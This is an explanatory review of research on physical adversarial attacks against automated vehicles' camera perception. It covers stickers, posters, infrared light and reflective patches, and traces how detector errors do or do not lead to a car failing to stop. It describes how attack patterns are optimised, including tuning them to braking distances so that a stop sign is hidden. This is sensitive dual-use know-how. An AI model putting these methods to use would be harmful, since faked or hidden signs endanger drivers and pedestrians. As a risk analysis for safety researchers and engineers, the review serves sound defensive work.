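# Physical adversarial attacks on automated vehicles' perception and the crash risk they imply

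## How a car perceives the road and what counts as an attack on it

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and software that picks out signs, lane lines, vehicles and pedestrians in its images. A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene outside the car that aims to make this software misread the road, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a printed sign where no sign belongs. The attacker doesn't touch the car or its computer. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on traffic signs since 2017, and the press has followed them closely, but few of the researchers tried to work out how much danger the attacks add to the road.

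An error in one image does not necessarily leave a car in the middle of a junction, because several pieces of software sit between the camera and the brakes. Any of them may pass the error on or keep it from affecting how the car drives.

### From the camera to the brakes

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) surveys 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. It divides the standard design of an automated vehicle into perception, planning and control. Suppose a car built this way approaches a stop sign.

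The camera delivers each image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per colour at each pixel. The detector, a neural network, turns that grid into a list of detections, each with a box marking part of the image, a label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The later stages work from this list, not the image.

Detectors miss signs even when nobody has tampered with them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 metres away down to 4 and ran the video through several detectors for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* The older YOLO v2 found the unaltered sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31% between 15 and 20, and in none beyond that. Its successor, YOLO v3, found the sign in every frame at 15 to 20 metres.

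Since single frames are this unreliable, the next stage is an object tracker, which links detections from different frames that probably belong to the same object. It predicts where the sign should appear next and corrects the prediction when the next frame's detections arrive. The tracker opens a record of an object only after a set number of consecutive detections, and deletes it only after a set number of consecutive misses. Baidu's Apollo, a software package for self-driving cars, requires four detections and six misses. A research design that Wang and colleagues also tried requires 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, six misses take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph covers about 3 metres. Forty misses take two seconds, in which the car covers about 22 metres, a large part of the approach to the sign.

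The planner receives the tracked objects and an estimate of the car's position, and works out a path and a speed. Here the plan is to slow down and stop at the line. The controller turns the plan into steering, accelerator and brake commands, repeatedly comparing the car's actual speed with the planned speed and correcting the difference.

Once a sign has entered the plan, the only remaining limit is the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. From 30 mph, a car needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, and about 26 metres at a gentler 3.4. If the sign enters the plan when the car is closer than that, the car can't stop in time.

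This process runs in a loop. When the car slows, the camera records later images from different positions than it would have at full speed, and the detector gets more frames in which to find the sign. Closed-loop tests include this feedback, but most published success rates come from tests closer to running a detector on stored photographs, which leaves it out.

Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the previous one being correct. If a stop sign is missing from the tracker's output, the planner has no picture to check and plans for a road without the sign. The usual remedy is sensor fusion, in which the car combines its cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Early fusion merges the raw data before any detection, while late fusion compares finished detections from each sensor. Fusion probably helps less with signs than with obstacles.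 Lidar can confirm that a flat object stands at the roadside, but in Khan and colleagues' scheme a lidar detection has a box and a score and no label, so the car still relies on the camera to read the sign.

### Why a small change can alter the output

Engineers train a detector by supervised learning. They collect a large set of images in which people have marked and named the objects, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Nothing in the procedure specifies which patterns the network should use. It may use the shape, colour and lettering by which a person recognises a stop sign, but it will also use anything else in the pixels that correlates with the label.

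Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it in a way that people could hardly see. The same change also fooled a second network trained on different images. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with two pictures of a panda that look identical to people, though the network labels only one of them "panda".

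*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to show how tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so that its output for an image x is w·x. Adding a small change η to the image makes the output w·x + w·η. If each pixel value changes by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. For the same ε and m, the output therefore changes more in a larger image. A colour image 300 pixels square has 270,000 values, and a change of ε to each adds to the total.

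Random changes mostly cancel out in that sum, so a designed pattern can shift it far more than ordinary dirt covering the same area. Goodfellow and colleagues applied designed changes to images of handwritten 3s and 7s, which raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily. Deep networks are not linear overall, but their builders make them behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train, and designed changes fool them too.

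This explains how small changes add up, but it explains less about why the weights respond to such patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns are real regularities in the training images. Some features still correlate with the correct label after the worst small change an attacker can make. Others are just as useful for predicting the label, but such a change reverses that correlation, and people cannot see these features.

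In one experiment, researchers altered training images slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified each one, then relabelled each image with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, every label looked wrong. A new network trained only on this set still did well on unaltered test images, so the invisible changes must have carried information that was useful for normal images too. If so, two networks with similar training data will tend to pick up similar fragile features, and a pattern designed against one may work on the other.

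Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that the field has no consensus on why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. They propose that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can alter one by slightly changing many others. In toy models with 100 features and 20 internal units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could show only that this training reduced overlap, and only through an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls overlap a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected the overlap account to the one based on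 fragile features. In a toy model where 70 of 100 features were designed to be fragile, training on adversarial examples made the model drop exactly those 70.

The dispute matters for road safety mainly because no theory yet predicts which pattern will fool which car, so someone has to find out by testing.

Someone using a sticker can alter only one patch of the scene, not every pixel in the camera's image as in these laboratory examples. The sticker's pattern also has to work as the car's distance, its angle and the light change, so the changes are usually large and visible. A passing driver would notice something stuck to the sign but would still read STOP.

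### Kinds of attack, and two ways of counting success

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, distinguish hiding attacks from appearing attacks. A hiding attack makes the system miss something that is there, such as a stop sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect something that is not. Changing the number that the software reads off a speed-limit sign has elements of both, because the software misses the true limit and detects a false one.

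Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers study white-box attacks to measure the worst case, but few roadside attackers would have that knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model. NIST's definition allows such an attacker to send the model inputs and observe its outputs, but makers of commercial sign readers keep their software closed, and Wang, Xie and colleagues know of no general way to reverse-engineer it. That leaves the black-box transfer attack, in which the attacker designs a pattern on a public model and tries it on the car, hoping that the two share a weakness. A high white-box success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on any particular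 car on sale.

An attack's component-level success rate is the share of images or video frames in which the attacked model gives the wrong output. An attack succeeds at the system level when the complete system produces a wrong result, such as a sign that never appears on the dashboard or a car that crosses the stop line.

The tracker alone can make these two measures differ widely. Suppose a sticker makes the detector miss a sign in 60% of frames, with each miss occurring independently. Under Apollo's settings, six misses in a row are enough to delete the sign. The chance that any given run of six frames is all misses is 0.6 to the sixth power, or about 5%. At a 90% miss rate it is 53%. If the tracker waits for 40 misses, the 60% sticker has practically no chance of deleting the sign. Real misses cluster at certain distances, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a sticker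 can fool the detector in most frames without making the car lose track of the sign. Appearing attacks need only a short run of false detections, so the odds are better for the attacker.

### What a misread sign can do in different vehicles

The usual scale for driving automation, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). When a car misreads a sign, it is more useful to know whether the driver or the car acts on the reading than to know the automation level.

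In many cars the software only displays information or warns the driver. If it misreads a sign, an icon is missing or shows the wrong number. The driver can still see the real sign, and harm follows only if they rely on the display instead. Wang, Xie and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign reading in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands, but this is little evidence of what the cars do with the readings. Only two of the four commercial models the team tested recognised stop signs, so the other two had no stop-sign recognition to attack.

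Other cars steer, brake or do both while a human driver supervises. These are Levels 1 and 2 in the scheme published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and the driver remains fully responsible. If such a car responds to signs, a hidden sign may leave it travelling too fast, and an invented one may cause false braking, meaning braking for an obstacle or sign that does not exist. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of the scale because it intervenes only for a moment, but this report includes it here because even brief hard braking can endanger the car behind.

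NHTSA says that every vehicle now for sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times, but drivers do not always give it. Under SAE's definitions, someone who stops watching the road is still the driver, so one cannot tell from a car's automation level whether anyone would catch a perception error in time. False braking is harder to catch in time than a missed stop sign, because a driver who sees the sign ahead has several seconds to notice that the car is not slowing, whereas false braking has already begun by the time there is anything to notice.

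Driverless vehicles have no supervising driver, so if the camera misses a stop sign, something else in the vehicle has to make up for it, perhaps a stored map or the detection of crossing traffic. A misread sign could do more harm in these vehicles than in any other, but they also have the most equipment for detecting the error. Waymo's robotaxis, which operate at Level 4, meaning within limited service areas, were open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). They completed about 1.5 million rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

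### The chain from a sticker to a crash

For an altered sign to cause a crash, a whole series of things has to go wrong:

1. Someone alters the scene, and a car that reads that part of the scene drives past.
2. The model errs, at the distances and in the light that the car actually meets.
3. The error persists for long enough to get through the tracker and any other safeguard.
4. The car acts on it by failing to slow, by braking or by steering.
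5. Nobody corrects it, neither a driver nor another part of the system.
6. Another road user is in the way.

The added risk is the number of times cars pass an altered scene, multiplied by the probability of each later step given all the steps before it. The probabilities must be conditional because the steps are not independent. For example, a sticker that works only at long range may often succeed at step 2 but fail at step 3. Multiplying an error rate from one car by a persistence rate from another would also be a mistake. The two kinds of attack need separate probabilities too. A hidden stop sign mostly endangers people crossing the junction, whom the supervising driver may see coming, while false braking mostly endangers the driver behind, who may be following too closely to stop.

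## Stickers and posters on stop signs

Researchers who attack sign recognition often choose the stop sign, because the danger of missing one is obvious. They cover it with a printed poster that still looks like a stop sign, or they stick a few printed shapes on it. An optimisation algorithm generates the pattern through a process much like the training of the network under attack.

### How an algorithm finds the pattern

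An attacker with a copy of the network adjusts the sticker's colours while keeping the network's trained weights fixed. An algorithm uses calculus to find how to change the colour of each pixel in the sticker to push the network's output towards the error the attacker wants. It changes each pixel slightly in that direction, recalculates, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wrote this as a search for the sticker pattern δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

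λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over views i of J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y\* )

The last term is the part that makes the network misread the sign. In it, f is the network, xᵢ is one photograph of the sign, and y\* is the false label the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". The loss J measures how far the network's output is from y\*, so a smaller J means the network is more confident in the false label. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can instead push the output away from the true one.

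Averaging over views makes the pattern usable outdoors. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial changes in brightness and position. The function Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern so that it lies on the sign in each photograph as a real sticker would. A pattern that works only from 5 metres gets a poor score because it fails in the other photographs. Engineers call this method expectation over transformation.

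The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the sticker may go. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their masks like graffiti because they expected people to ignore graffiti. The first term, ‖M·δ‖, measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size counts. A high λ gives a fainter pattern and usually a weaker attack. The non-printability score (NPS) is zero for colours that a printer can reproduce and grows as the pattern's colours move away from them.

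Distance is a problem even with the averaging. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a 76-centimetre stop sign that is 150 pixels wide at 5 metres is only 30 pixels wide at 25 metres. Each pixel then covers about 2.5 centimetres of the sign, and any finer detail in the sticker blurs into its surroundings.

### What the 2017 experiment tested

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two networks they had built from published designs. Both were classifiers, which name the single object that fills a picture. This is a simpler job than a detector's, which includes finding the object in a whole scene. The first network, LISA-CNN, was trained on 17 common US signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The second, GTSRB-CNN, was trained on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and scored 95.7%.

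For the stationary tests, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. LISA-CNN labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs with the poster, all 15 with black and white stickers in an abstract arrangement, and 10 of 15 with stickers that looked like graffiti. Similar abstract stickers made GTSRB-CNN output "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15. Some of the margins were small. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN classified the sign with abstract stickers as the speed limit with 37% confidence and as a stop sign with 31%.

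In the drive-by tests, a phone on a car filmed the approach to the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph, and the team checked every tenth frame. LISA-CNN gave the false speed limit in every sampled frame of the poster and in 84.8% of those showing the abstract stickers. For GTSRB-CNN and its stickers, the figure was 87.5%.

The stickers fooled research models that were not connected to any brakes, although press accounts sometimes say they fooled a self-driving car. The car in the experiment only carried the phone that recorded the video. The researchers had also cropped each frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture, which a self-driving car would have to do for itself. With partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the intended label in an average of 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong label, the rates were 90% and 100%. Eykholt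 and colleagues designed every pattern with full knowledge of the target network and left open whether the method would work on an unknown one.

### The objection from moving cars

Also in July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an approaching car would read most frames of an altered sign correctly. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were so small, these distances were like viewing a real sign from a few metres away. They then ran the photographs of the prints through YOLO, a widely used family of detectors.

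At 0.5 metres, the pattern that worked best at close range cut YOLO's detection rate to 45% of its rate for unaltered prints. At 1.5 metres, the figure was 96%. Another pattern worked better from further away, which fits the paper's claim that each pattern has a distance at which it works best. The comparison at 1.5 metres is weak, though, because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints at that distance, leaving few detections for the attack to remove.

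Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards them with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. The team concluded that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would identify the sign correctly.

None of their three methods averaged over viewpoints, so the experiment showed little about patterns designed to work at different distances. They tested such patterns in October, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from Eykholt and colleagues' experiment. Both detectors found the altered sign in every photograph. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the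 real ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed the classifiers' greater vulnerability to cropping. Cutting each frame to the edges of the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle before classification. Detectors place their boxes less exactly, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. They also use an object's surroundings to identify it. The two classifiers also worked on images only 32 pixels square, so a sticker had fewer pixels to counteract.

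This was a fair test of whether the stickers threatened a detector, and they didn't. But nobody had designed those stickers to fool a detector, and Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object. Two months later, they reported doing so themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their objects fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the patterns had to be large.

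### Patterns designed for detectors

The original team replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They attacked YOLO v2, which divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes in each cell, or 1,805 in all. If any box's stop-sign score passes the threshold, the network still detects a sign. They therefore redefined J as the highest stop-sign score in any box and had the algorithm minimise it. Early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so they also had the algorithm place and rotate the sign at random. They replaced the penalty on size with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns work from further away.

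Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, made two more changes. They placed the sign in realistic street scenes while designing the pattern, and they changed J to also reward patterns that disturbed the network's intermediate calculations. Against YOLO v3, with the camera facing the sign, the realistic scenes raised the average success rate from 31% to 53%, and the change to J raised it to 60%.

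Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, added blur and low resolution to the set of views to imitate a camera in a moving car. They used a 40 km/h speed-limit sign because the production car they wanted to test recognised only speed limits, though the paper is often cited as a stop-sign attack.

All three teams filmed their altered signs outdoors and counted the frames in which the detector missed them:

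| Work | Target | Range | Missed by the target | Missed by other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v2 | up to 9 m | 63.5% | 18.9% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | YOLO v2 | up to 9 m | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, stickers | YOLO v3 | 5 to 25 m | 60% head-on, 83% at 60 degrees | mostly below 20% |
| Jia and colleagues, altered 40 km/h sign | YOLO v5 | up to 30 m | 96.5% | 71% to 98% |

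A pattern can therefore work across most of a vehicle's approach to a sign, at least against a known model. Lu and colleagues had asked in July 2017 whether this was possible, and had said that if it was not, adversarial examples might be only a curiosity. At these miss rates, a majority vote over frames would still miss the sign.

The three results are not equally strong evidence. Eykholt and colleagues give no miss rate for an untouched sign in the same place, so it is unclear how many of the misses their patterns caused. The short range is a bigger weakness, because a car travelling at 30 mph needs well over 9 metres to brake, so a miss in the last 9 metres comes too late to matter.

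Zhao and colleagues tested the distances that matter, and their attack was strongest there. Averaged over four angles, YOLO v3 missed the sign in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 metres and in 70% between 10 and 15. The attack weakened close up, where the detector had more pixels of the real sign to work with, whereas Lu and colleagues had expected patterns to weaken with distance. When the sign was filmed with a phone from a car moving at 6 and 30 km/h, the miss rate was between 60% and 75%.

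Jia and colleagues' 96.5% success rate also comes from a moving car, at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day. In their stationary tests, success fell to 50% on a cloudy day at 25 to 30 metres straight ahead. At night it dropped below 70% at 10 to 15 metres, which they attribute to reflections.

Lu and colleagues were right that a sign's surroundings affect how well an attack works. YOLO v3 missed Zhao and colleagues' altered sign in 100% of frames when it was indoors without its pole, but missed an altered sign in 53% of frames outdoors on a pole, as at a real junction. A laboratory test can therefore make an attack look nearly twice as effective as it would be on a street.

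Their doubts are also fairly well supported for models the attacker has not seen. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers lost most of their effect in the same kind of outdoor test on Faster R-CNN. The patterns that Zhao and colleagues designed on Faster R-CNN transferred much better than those designed on YOLO v3, with 58% to 78% success outdoors on other detectors, so transfer depends heavily on which model the attacker uses to design the pattern. Jia and colleagues reported high transfer rates, but their detectors were all trained on the same collection of Chinese road signs. A carmaker's detector will have been trained on different images, so I expect a lower rate there, although a 2021 production car did fail to display the limit after passing Jia and colleagues' altered sign. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, had already fooled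 a commercial system with printed speed-limit signs.

None of these frame counts shows whether a car would fail to stop, which Wang and colleagues later examined with complete driving systems.

### Posters that a detector labels as stop signs

Appearing attacks use the same kind of calculation for the opposite purpose, raising the stop-sign score of a pattern that people would not take for a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues tried this in 2018 with stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, filmed from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called the result preliminary.

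Zhao and colleagues printed a 60-centimetre poster with one pattern nested inside another. The inner pattern works at short range, where the poster is large in the image, and the whole poster works at longer range. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 detected a stop sign in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. In sunshine, the detection rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres. From a moving car, the rate was between 63% and 81%.

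These posters look like coloured noise, which a passer-by might well report. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make more natural-looking ones. Its method, DiffSign, generates a picture from a text description. A detector scores the picture as a possible stop sign, and the algorithm adjusts the generator's inputs, not the individual pixels, to raise that score. The result may look like street art or an advertisement, and one example includes a panda. A second model, which compares pictures with text, helps to keep recognisable features of the real sign out of the picture, since a poster with a readable STOP on it would be a fake sign.

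Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign in three settings, and the results for stop signs and other signs differ:

- **Printed posters, filmed outdoors.** YOLO v5 reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. For the stop-sign poster the rate was 85.4% in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For a 5 km/h speed limit it stayed above 96% in all three.
- **Simulation.** A simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older patterns, which the detector picked up only at short range.
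- **Production cars.** Two cars displayed a false sign in 97% of passes, but the signs were a 5 km/h limit and a children-crossing warning. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs at all, and the team did not try the stop-sign poster on the other.

The claim that such a poster would make a real car stop therefore depends on the simulation. The evidence that the poster also fools other detectors is better. When it was straight ahead in sunshine, six detectors that had not been used to design it detected a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames. In a separate digital comparison, Zhao and colleagues' older pattern transferred much less well, scoring 98.6% on the detector it was designed for and at most 20.4% on seven others.

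Ma and colleagues also showed the pictures to 121 people. Only 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a picture of an actual stop sign. However, only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life, though this was more than the 12% for Zhao and colleagues' pattern.

### Edge patches and patches for several detectors

Other recent work tries to make hiding or misreading attacks less visible. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the pattern to a thin ring around the edge of the sign, covering on average less than a tenth of the image. Drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle, so they are less likely to notice a change at the rim. A generator network draws the ring, and extra terms in the objective keep its colour and texture close to the sign's.

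On stored images, the best success rates ranged from 80% to 92% across four networks, all of them classifiers, as in 2017. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone and cropped the photographs before classification. They report that the attack worked across distances and angles, but Lu and colleagues' objection to cropping applies here too, and the test involved no vehicle. The ring may also be noticeable, because Ji and colleagues set their colour threshold at a difference of 12, on a scale where they describe 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable. They judged concealment by image-similarity scores rather than by asking people.

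In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make patches that also work on detectors they were not designed against. Their algorithm designs one patch against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together and adjusts the weight given to each during the search, so that the patch does not rely on the quirks of either. They measured the effect by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On a standard set of everyday photographs, a third detector, SSD, scored 57 with plain grey patches on the objects and 32 with the designed ones.

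That is a real loss on a detector the algorithm never used, but it is weak evidence about stop signs. The patches were on many kinds of objects in the photographs, on trucks in a driving simulator, and mostly on people and vehicles in the printed tests. Zhu and colleagues show example pictures from the printed tests but give no success rates for them.

### Infrared light and reflective patches

An attacker can also use near-infrared light, which people cannot see but camera sensors detect unless a filter blocks it. In 2024, Takami Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser onto real traffic signs, and cameras without a filter recorded a bright mark on the sign. They tested four cameras with research recognition models and reported success rates of up to 100% indoors and at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle. A carmaker can stop this attack by fitting cameras with an infrared filter.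 The attack also needs someone to aim a laser at the sign, whereas a sticker stays in place by itself. Ji and colleagues note that optical attacks in general need special equipment and suitable lighting.

Retroreflective patches need no equipment at the roadside. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, which is why road signs shine in headlights. Also in 2024, Go Tsuruoka and colleagues proposed patches of this material that are inconspicuous by day but shine into the camera of an approaching car at night. They presented the idea as work in progress, so the evidence is early. The driver sits close to the headlights and would see much of the same glare, so would notice the patch more easily than pedestrians or daytime traffic would.

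## Whether a fooled detector makes a car miss a stop sign

A car whose detector misses a stop sign in most frames may still stop for it. For years after the first sticker experiments, researchers counted missed frames but rarely tested how a car would respond to them. In *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported early tests on a complete driving system. Two well-known attacks had no effect at ordinary speeds. The same group then published a fuller study in simulation and another on production cars, and most of the evidence still comes from those two studies.

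### Filmed signs and a simulated car

For the simulation study, Wang and colleagues chose the most successful published attack against each of four detectors. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt the Eykholt and Jia teams' attacks from the papers and used sign images that Zhao's team supplied. The rebuilt Eykholt stickers hid the sign in 61% of frames at close range, compared with 63.5% in the original test.

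The researchers printed the signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone along the path a car would take. Earlier teams had usually moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car in its lane doesn't do. The researchers filmed from 45 metres away down to 4 and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance bands.

The team then used these rates in a driving simulator. As a simulated car approached a stop sign, they randomly dropped detections of the sign at the rate measured in the filmed tests for that distance. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, each detection in that range had a 60% chance of being dropped. The rest of the driving software was an ordinary tracker, the planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance package. In this closed-loop test, the car approached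 ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, from varying starting points, and the team counted how often it crossed the stop line.

The car did not cross the stop line in any run, even though the stickers designed against YOLO v2 had hidden the sign from the detector in 71.2% of filmed frames. The average across the five pairings of attack and detector was about 45%. The attacks were essentially white-box, meaning they were designed with knowledge of the detector they targeted, so poor transfer between detectors does not explain the result.

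### Why the car stopped anyway

The stickers added less than five percentage points to the 71.2%. That figure is a plain average over the nine distance bands, and the same average for the clean sign is 66.4%. Beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 could not find even a clean sign. The stickers worked only within 10 metres. They cut the detection rate from 100% to 90% between 5 and 10 metres, and from 100% to 58% inside 5 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

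A car braking hard from 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop. By the time these stickers began to work, the car had already detected the sign and started to slow down.

Tracking makes the attack harder still. Wang and colleagues give the example of Zhao's altered sign and YOLO v3 at 30 mph, where the braking distance is about 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. Apollo's tracker opens a record of a sign after four detections in a row, and if misses are independent, any given four frames have a 67% chance of meeting that requirement. The car spends about seven frames in that range, so it will usually have a record of the sign before it must brake. Six misses in a row would delete the record, but under the same assumption the chance of this in any given six frames is less than one in a million.

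The result of zero violations is less certain at the higher speeds. One table in the study reports no violations at any of the three speeds, for clean or altered signs. A later table omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph because, Wang and colleagues explain, it includes only settings in which the car always stopped for a clean sign. This conflicts with the first table, since it implies that the car sometimes failed to stop for a clean sign in the omitted settings. The filmed detection rates suggest that the later table is right. YOLO v2 detected the clean sign in only 31% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, too few for the tracker to start tracking it reliably before a car at 30 mph has to brake. The attack with the 71.2% figure was therefore probably tested fairly only at 25 mph.

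The result also depends on the car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared. When the team limited braking to a gentler 3.4, a car approaching Jia's original sign at 35 mph crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving package. But a car braking that gently from 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that range YOLO v5 detected even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames. The study gives no clean-sign result for gentle braking, so some of these cars might have overrun the line even without the attack.

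### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues concluded that the older attacks failed because their designers had considered only the detector. The algorithm that computes a sticker averages over views of the sign at many sizes, and the earlier teams had drawn those sizes evenly from a wide range. But a car approaching at constant speed records many frames in which the sign is small and few in which it is large. The sign's distance is proportional to 1/s, where s is its width in the image, so the car travels a distance proportional to 1/s² for each small increase in s.

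Many of those sizes also don't affect the outcome, because the car is either too close to stop in time or too far away to detect even a clean sign. The team's redesigned attack, SysAdv, concentrates on the distances in between and weights the sizes as a moving camera would capture them. It can use any of the older attacks' calculations.

Designing a pattern for a narrower range of sizes makes it much more effective, because it is hard to make one pattern work at every size. In a purely simulated comparison, a pattern designed for a narrow range hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 81% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 1% for a pattern designed for a wide range.

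Wang and colleagues printed and filmed the SysAdv signs and ran the simulation again:

| Detector | Original attack | Speed | Runs over the line, original | Runs over the line, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Eykholt and colleagues | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | Jia and colleagues | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | Jia and colleagues | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | Jia and colleagues | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
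| YOLO v5 | Jia and colleagues | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | Jia and colleagues | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. The 10% in the table comes from runs with an extra change that made the pattern smoother. Without that change, no run at that speed crossed the line.

The average success rate over all distances does not predict these results. Against YOLO v5, SysAdv hid the stop sign in 62.3% of frames, fewer than the 71.2% for the YOLO v2 stickers that never made a car miss it. But SysAdv hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, and a car at 35 mph has to start braking about 20 metres from the sign.

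Higher speed helped the attacker because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign, where the sign is small in the image and these patterns work best. At 25 mph, the pattern has to keep hiding the sign until the car is about 10 metres away, but against YOLO v5 it hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

An attack that hides a stop sign from the detector can make a complete driving system cross the stop line without stopping, at least when the attacker knows the detector and the car has only its camera to find the sign. The simulation treated each frame's miss as independent, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. This could bias the result in either direction, because the tracker deletes more records during longer runs of misses and creates more during longer runs of detections.

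The finding that older attacks fail in a complete system also doesn't hold for every object. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector. Collisions occurred in 47% of runs on average with the original pattern and 82% with the SysAdv version, but the study gives no collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt.

### Tests of the redesigned attack by another team

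Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, reused SysAdv to test a defence, and their results for the undefended detector are a partial replication. They fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. The undefended detector missed the sign in none of the frames between 20 and 12 metres, 78% between 12 and 8 metres, all of them between 8 and 4 metres, and 46% inside 4 metres.

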